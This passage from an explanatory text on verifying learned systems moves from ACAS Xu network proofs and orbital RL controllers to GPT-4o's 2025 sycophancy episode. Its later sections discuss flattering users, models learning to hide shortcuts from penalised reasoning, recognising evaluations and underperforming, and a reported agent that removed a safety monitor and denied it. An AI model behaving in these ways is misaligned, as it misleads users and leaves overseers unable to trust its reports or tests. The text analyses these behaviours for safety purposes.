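The 35 failures in the second row reflected a problem with the requirement. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The proof tool found the violations, and people then had to decide whether the requirement was what they wanted.

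The failure in the last row was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

### What the tools can handle now

Reluplex is now mostly of historical interest. The leading tools first compute quick, rough limits on each unit's output, and split the problem only when those limits are too loose. In the two-unit network, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the network's output, which is their sum, must be between 0 and 2. That range is correct but too loose to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1, because it includes cases where both units produce 1 at once, which cannot happen. Splitting the inputs at zero lowers the limit to 1, because one unit is off in each half.

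*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that there were 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools from 11 teams. The ACAS Xu networks were still among the problems, alongside VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. A network's inclusion does not mean that the tools solved every problem about it.

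In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed limits for a network with one layer of 262,144 units and more than a billion weights. They also obtained a complete proof for a modern image classifier. Memory was their main obstacle, so they divided the work between two graphics processors.

However, the difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it must cover as well as the size of the network. Proofs about image classifiers usually cover slight changes to one picture, whereas a controller needs proofs over wide ranges of speed and angle. Reluplex ran out of time on one of its 300-unit networks partly because the requirement covered a large range of inputs.

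Rounding also complicates these proofs. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits slightly, so the judges could in principle have had to accept both one tool's proof of a requirement and another tool's counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because a result very close to the limit may still differ on another computer.

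### Correct answers that lead to a collision

All the requirements that Katz and colleagues tested concern the network's output at a single moment. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the drone moves after each advisory and on the network's next advisory.

One rule forbids issuing "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. A network could advise strong turns to the left, right, right and left, for one second each, and every advisory would satisfy the rule. But after four seconds the drone would be back on its original heading and still flying toward the intruder.

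Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed easy conditions, in which the intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone obeyed each advisory at once. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

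They worked backwards from the collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and a few other conditions. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks from there to see whether the advisory given would have led to that group. They repeated this second by second. If the chain reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, they had traced a complete flight from a normal start to a suspected collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed each suspected collision on the original networks without rounding.

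The first real collision usually turned up in less than a minute. In one encounter, the network began turning the drone as soon as the intruder was in range, but the drone was too slow to get clear in time. In another, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the network turned the drone back into it.

A third collision happened after 159 seconds. A few seconds before it, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, and Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the switch. Fregat's computer had a similar fault in 2017, when it treated 360 degrees as different from zero.

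Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, they found about one collision in every 14 batches. In 150 million of those runs, no colliding drone flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

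The same method can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collisions. The proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so an engineer relying on the proof would have to deploy that version.

These results do not show that ACAS Xu as a whole is dangerous. The networks were an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did not run the same tests on the original table, so it is unclear how many of the collisions came from training. A slow drone may sometimes be unable to avoid a collision whatever it does. Engineers usually judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the collisions it prevents with those it causes, and ACAS Xu could prevent far more than it causes. But a system can do well by that measure and still cause collisions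 in encounters like the one from behind, in which the drone would have been safe without it.

A proof about a network's individual outputs applies to far more inputs than a test does, but it leaves out the sequence of outputs. Separate tests of Polyus's turn and its covers would also have left out the sequence.

### A satellite that learned to turn

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. It carried an ordinary attitude controller, and the Würzburg team later uploaded a learned one. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned controller's training and first flights.

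Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the rate of turn and the speeds of the three reaction wheels, and returns a torque for each wheel. The team trained it entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a large reward for coming within about one degree of the target, a smaller one for moving toward it, and penalties for moving away or turning too fast. The simulator varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15 per cent, along with its orbit, sensor errors and magnetism, so that the network would not depend on one exact model.

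The first test took place on 30 October 2025. The network turned the satellite through about 149 degrees, settled within one degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds, and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

The operators had tightened the safety limits after the original training, so the team trained the network further for a billion one-second steps, equal to about 32 years of simulated flight. It flew the new version in December:

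| Date | Manoeuvres | Time to settle within one degree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December | 1 | 132 seconds, with a wheel that stopped responding for several seconds |
| 13 December | 1 | 58 seconds, including delays as the wheels started |
| 15 December | 6, from different attitudes | 52 to 124 seconds |
| 17 December | 7, mostly the same 120-degree turn | 44 to 96 seconds |

The simulator had predicted 14 to 38 seconds for the manoeuvres of 17 December. The real wheels could take up to 20 seconds to start and sometimes ignored commands at low speed, but the simulator included neither problem. The team deliberately left it uncorrected to see whether the network could cope with a satellite that differed from the simulated one it had trained on. It could, but the manoeuvres took longer than predicted.

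InnoCube's ordinary controller settled within one degree in only five of 13 comparable manoeuvres. This is weak evidence that the learned controller is better, because engineers had tuned the ordinary one for a mission that needed pointing only to within 17 degrees. The ordinary controller's commands were also smoother.

The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's gyroscopes, because InnoCube has no star tracker and the team did not use its Sun sensors in these tests. If a gyroscope had an uncorrected error of 0.01 degrees per second, the satellite would drift one degree in 100 seconds while its telemetry still showed it on target. So the tests show that the network controlled the measured attitude well, but they cannot show exactly where the satellite was pointing.

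A monitor called the Safety Cage watched the network but never had to act. If the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second or crossed another limit, the monitor would have switched the controller off and left the satellite drifting. That is a safe fallback for InnoCube, which has solar panels on all its long sides and generates power even while tumbling.

All 15 of the December manoeuvres succeeded, but the sample is small. A controller that failed one manoeuvre in six would still complete 15 in a row about one time in 15, if the failures were independent. Proofs could help. By a rough count, the network has only about 11,000 adjustable numbers, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Its units respond smoothly instead of switching on and off, so Reluplex would not work on it, but newer tools can handle many smooth functions. Engineers might prove, for example, that the network never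 speeds up a turn that is already too fast. A proof about the whole manoeuvre would also need a model of the wheels, and it would not account for the 20-second delay unless that model included it. Djebko and colleagues list formal verification as future work.

The University of Würzburg planned to continue attitude-control experiments on InnoCube until June 2026. *Learning in Orbit* (Rowen and Chung, 2026) reports 12 experiments on another spacecraft over about a year, including attitude control with a network that interpreted thermal images. A requirement for that network is harder to write because someone has to define the correct reading of each image.

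### A robot inside the space station

Djebko and colleagues call theirs the first AI-based attitude controller to work in orbit. Whether it was depends on whether a robot flying inside a space station counts, because the US Naval Research Laboratory had already tested a learned controller in the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes that test, which used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that flies around the station's cabin with electric fans.

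They too trained the network by reinforcement learning in simulation, varying the targets and, in some experiments, the masses. NASA first checked the software on a robot that floated on air above a granite table. In about seven minutes aboard the station, Astrobee left its dock, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and tried twice to dock again.

The first attempt failed, possibly because the robot misjudged its position. When the position error passed a preset limit, the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator started a second attempt, and the network docked the robot even though the radio link dropped out.

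The network was less accurate than the standard controller but stayed within Astrobee's limits. The failed docking is probably the most useful result for safety because it tested the fallback in flight, which InnoCube's successful manoeuvres could not do. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot yet verify such controllers as formally as traditional ones.

### From checking code to checking data

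Standards for airborne software generally call for developers to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. This is not enough for a network like InnoCube's, because the satellite's program can run many different networks and the behaviour comes from a separate file of about 105 kB that operators can replace by command. An inspector could approve every line of the program and still not know how the satellite would turn. Titan had the same problem on a smaller scale when one wrong constant ruined a flight, although the program that used it was correct.

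SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examines why the aviation industry cannot reliably apply its existing standards to AI. In 2019, SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to write a new standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target publication date.

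The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation.

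The new approach is often called learning assurance. In a 2026 summary, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared set of conditions. Developers must still write requirements and test against them, but they must also control how they collect, select and label data, and show that the data represents the conditions the system will meet. For ACAS Xu, this would mean checking that the training examples covered the table properly, including rare combinations of speed and angle. For a controller trained in simulation, the simulator supplies the data, so errors in the simulator matter as much as mislabelled examples would.

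One objection is that people can judge whether data is representative only if they know which conditions matter. InnoCube's simulator left out the wheels' delays, and reviewers who did not know about them would have approved its data. Good data also cannot correct errors in what a network is trained to copy. If the ACAS Xu table gave dangerous advice in some encounter, a network that copied it perfectly would give the same advice.

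Another objection is that careful records show how developers built a network, not what it will do. This is a strong argument against approving a controller on its paperwork alone, but a weaker one against EASA's approach, which also requires verification and robustness testing. Proofs like those of Katz and colleagues could supply some of the evidence for this, and Bak and Tran's work suggests that regulators should also ask for evidence about the whole manoeuvre.

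The rules may also remove some of the advantages of learning. Chapin and colleagues hope to train and deploy new behaviours in minutes to hours, but this would be difficult if every new version needed its own evidence. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will at first limit how critical an AI system's task can be, and will not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. The ban seems right for now, because a controller that changes after approval is no longer the one that engineers checked. Hitomi, for example, broke up after operators sent it untested settings.

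The first rules also don't cover the kind of learning used on the recent flights. EASA's first proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, as the ACAS Xu networks did. A later document, a proposed new issue of EASA's concept paper, deals with reinforcement learning and with systems that operate with no person present. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate study of what reinforcement learning would need beyond the joint standard, with a target date of mid-2027. The controllers on InnoCube and Astrobee, both trained by reinforcement learning, had flown by the end of 2025.

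## GPT-4o in 2025: a learned system without a complete specification

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it four days later. Djebko and colleagues could count a manoeuvre on InnoCube as a success once the satellite settled within one degree of its target, but nobody has a comparable number for how agreeable a chatbot should be.

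The update changed GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Researchers call the fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model shapes its answers to please whoever is judging them. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

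OpenAI published that account on 2 May, after a shorter one on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the April account "relatively thin" but compared the May one to a good postmortem on a computer outage. The May account is still a company's report on itself. It doesn't include test scores or the number of testers, and OpenAI offered its explanation of the cause only as an early assessment.

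### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

OpenAI starts with a network already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the training program rates the model's answers and makes highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

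The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users would give them 5 and 9. If $M$ is the main signal's rating, $U$ is the users' rating and $w$ is the weight on user feedback, an answer scores

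$$(1-w)M + wU.$$

Suppose engineers make two changes. They raise $w$ from zero to 0.3, and they let the model use its memory to flatter people more personally, so that users would rate the flattering answer 10 instead of 9.

| Changes in place | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| User feedback only | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Memory only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Both | 7.1 | 7.2 |

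An engineer who tested the two changes separately would approve both, just as separate tests of Polyus's turn and its covers would have passed. The actual cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy may have been different. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Good results and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI put the combined model through its usual checks:

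| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared questions, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test | How a small group of users responded to the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model felt right to experienced staff | Some thought it was slightly off |

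None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a test that a new version had to pass.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering users, the flattery would also improve its test results. Analex had a similar problem on Titan IV, where its reference list came from the constants it was supposed to check.

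A small trial can also miss rare harm. Suppose the update would lead one user in 100,000 to make a seriously bad decision. A trial with 50,000 users would have about a 61 per cent chance of including no such case, but there would be about 5,000 cases among 500 million users. Even if the trial included one, the user might well have clicked thumbs-up after such an encouraging conversation.

Only the hands-on testers noticed anything wrong. In their sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as the company intends. Some felt that this model did not, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

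OpenAI then had to weigh the testers' unease against the good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it made no particular announcement. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded from user feedback and other early signs that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

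### The two warnings compared

| | Polyus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers changed | The use of an old timing tag | Reward signals, memory and data |
| Warning before release | A recording of the amplifiers losing power | Some testers' sense that the model was off |
| Who had received the warning | Nobody, because the records stayed undecoded | OpenAI, which weighed it before launching |
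| What the warning could be compared with | The planned flight sequence | No agreed threshold |
| Remedy after release | None in time | Restoring the previous version |

The Polyus recording showed whether the amplifiers had power at a given second, and the flight plan required them to have it. A tester's unease about a chatbot is harder to settle, because two careful people can disagree about how warmly it should praise a business plan without either having misread anything. OpenAI's position was closer to that of the managers in Denver, who heard about the odd readings on Titan IV and accepted a reassuring explanation.

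Letting any tester's unease block a launch would have stopped this update, but probably many good ones too, because people who know a product well often dislike changes in its style. A more practical rule would require staff to turn the unease into a question they can test before launch. For example, they could have given a hundred bad business plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each praised them. Staff wouldn't need to agree on the right amount of praise to decide how large an increase deserves a closer look.

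OpenAI's remedies partly achieve this. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and the A/B tests looked good.

Because OpenAI could withdraw the update, it could reasonably launch with less certainty than Polyus's engineers needed. But withdrawing the update could not undo a decision that somebody had already made after ChatGPT encouraged it. Withdrawal is also less useful for models that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. A developer that lets people download a model also cannot recall their copies.

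### What the Model Spec can and cannot settle

When OpenAI released the update, its Model Spec already included guidance against this behaviour, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. The Spec, first published in May 2024, is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' guidance, cites the April update as a case of behaviour that the Spec prohibited.

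A system can lack a complete specification and still have plenty of guidance. For example, a head teacher cannot define good teaching exactly, but can forbid teachers to hit pupils and describe a good lesson well enough that experienced colleagues usually recognise one.

The Model Spec has a similar mixture of exact rules and descriptions. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

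The Spec also has a chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then those from users. Guidelines come last, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. In the 2025 edition's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

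Some parts of the Spec are much easier to test than others:

| Guidance | Possible test | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's instruction outranks a user's | Give the model conflicting instructions and see which it follows | Whether two instructions really conflict |
| The model must not help anyone build a nuclear weapon | Ask for help in many different ways | Whether a physics answer counts as help |
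| The model must not take a side just because a user seems to want it to | Ask the same factual question as users with opposite opinions | How far the tone may differ |
| The model should act with care | Ask people to grade its answers | Nearly everything |

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports broad improvement across its models over time. A small set can show that a model breaks a rule in ordinary cases, but it provides little evidence about unusual ones. If another language model grades the answers, it may share the tested model's mistakes, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

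Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers. Examples close to a boundary are more useful for testing because, like an engineer's tolerance, they help define how much deviation is acceptable. Two readers can agree about every easy example and still disagree about whether an answer to a grieving user was too flattering.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. When a model departs from the Spec, the company may change either one. Changing the Spec is sometimes right. When ACAS Xu networks broke a written requirement, for example, engineers decided that the behaviour was harmless and accepted the networks. But a company that writes the standard, trains the model and decides when to launch could also lower the standard to suit the model. Publishing each edition at least lets outsiders notice such changes. Mowshowitz found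 that the 2026 revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to a level that users can override.

### A penalty in the wrong place

The program that trains a model is ordinary software, and it can have an exact specification even if the model cannot. For example, engineers might accidentally apply a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes out before answering. The model could then learn to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

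Before training starts, engineers can test the requirement that this penalty must never act on the written reasoning. They could give the training program prepared transcripts in which a shortcut appears only in the reasoning, and check that no penalty reaches that text. They would need a list of everything the penalty acts on and a trial run of the real program, but they would not need to understand the network or agree on what makes a good answer. The same two precautions would have exposed the link between Polyus's covers and its thrusters.

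Such a mistake would also damage a source of evidence. Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out how it reached an answer, and penalizing that reasoning can teach the model to leave out its faults without correcting them.

GPT-4o had a different problem. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the training program applied the wrong weights, so the code would probably have passed a check. But the intended weights did not produce the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Verification should catch a misplaced penalty, but OpenAI needed validation to catch its mistake.

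### When a model recognises a test

Tests are useful only if a system behaves in them as it does in real use. The logic unit on Polyus would have cut the power on the Kharkov rig just as it did in flight, because a relay has no way to detect that it is being tested. But a language model may pick up signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually easy chance to misbehave, and behave better than it otherwise would.

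Hand-written software can also behave differently during a test, if somebody programs it to. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. A trained model could learn similar behavior without anyone intending it.

Developers now have to consider this possibility when they assess a model. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's language models, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If a model deliberately did badly on those tests, developers could miss a dangerous ability.

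OpenAI's revised Model Spec includes a root rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. Mowshowitz argues that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. Compliance with either version would be hard to check, because the test would itself be an evaluation that the model might recognise.

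Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. Testers would see it misbehave in 0.1 per cent of their runs, so they would need about ten times as many runs to find the problem as they would if it recognised none. If it recognised every test, more runs would not reveal the problem.

Tests that use real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 had this advantage but measured the wrong thing. Monitoring a model in service also helps, but the monitor may need protection from the model. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. InnoCube's engineers did not face that risk because their network could only set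 the torque of three wheels.

### Writing the missing specification

A proof does not depend on how a model behaves in a test, but it needs an exact requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to supply one. Developers would build a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then have to prove that the system meets the specification within the world model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

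Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu had all these parts on a small scale. The world model consisted of simple assumptions about how the two aircraft moved, the specification was the 500-foot limit, and the verifier was the backward search.

Harm is much harder to define in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and on values people disagree about, and it doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything important about a model's behaviour. Encouraging someone to leave a job may be kind or reckless, depending on facts the chatbot does not have. The world model might be even harder to define, because it would have to predict how a sentence affects its reader.

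Supporters of the proposal can reply that a safety specification can cover a few serious harms rather than everything people value, and leave the rest to other methods. It can also be cautious, ruling out some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. Developers could start with systems that do limited tasks, such as scheduling power stations, where engineers already have exact limits on voltage and frequency. AI could help draft the world models and specifications, as long as people can inspect them.

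This reply works well for power stations but less well for GPT-4o. Many of the chatbot's flattering answers might have been harmful only when repeated, so a rule that allowed ordinary encouragement could have allowed most of them too. A stricter rule might have made the chatbot useless to someone who wanted encouragement for a good reason.

Proofs also depend on the world model being right. If engineers had modelled Polyus from diagrams that left out the link between the covers and the thrusters' power, a perfect verifier could have proved that the thrusters would keep their power throughout the turn. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to allow for uncertainty, which helps when people know roughly what they are unsure about, but helps less with a connection everyone has forgotten.

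Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The verifier has probably advanced the most since 2024. Tools can now handle much larger networks than Reluplex could, and AI systems have become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Neither advance determines how much flattery is too much. OpenAI's 2026 revision of the Model Spec kept the rule against telling people what they want to hear, but dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, the area where some testers had felt uneasy about GPT-4o.
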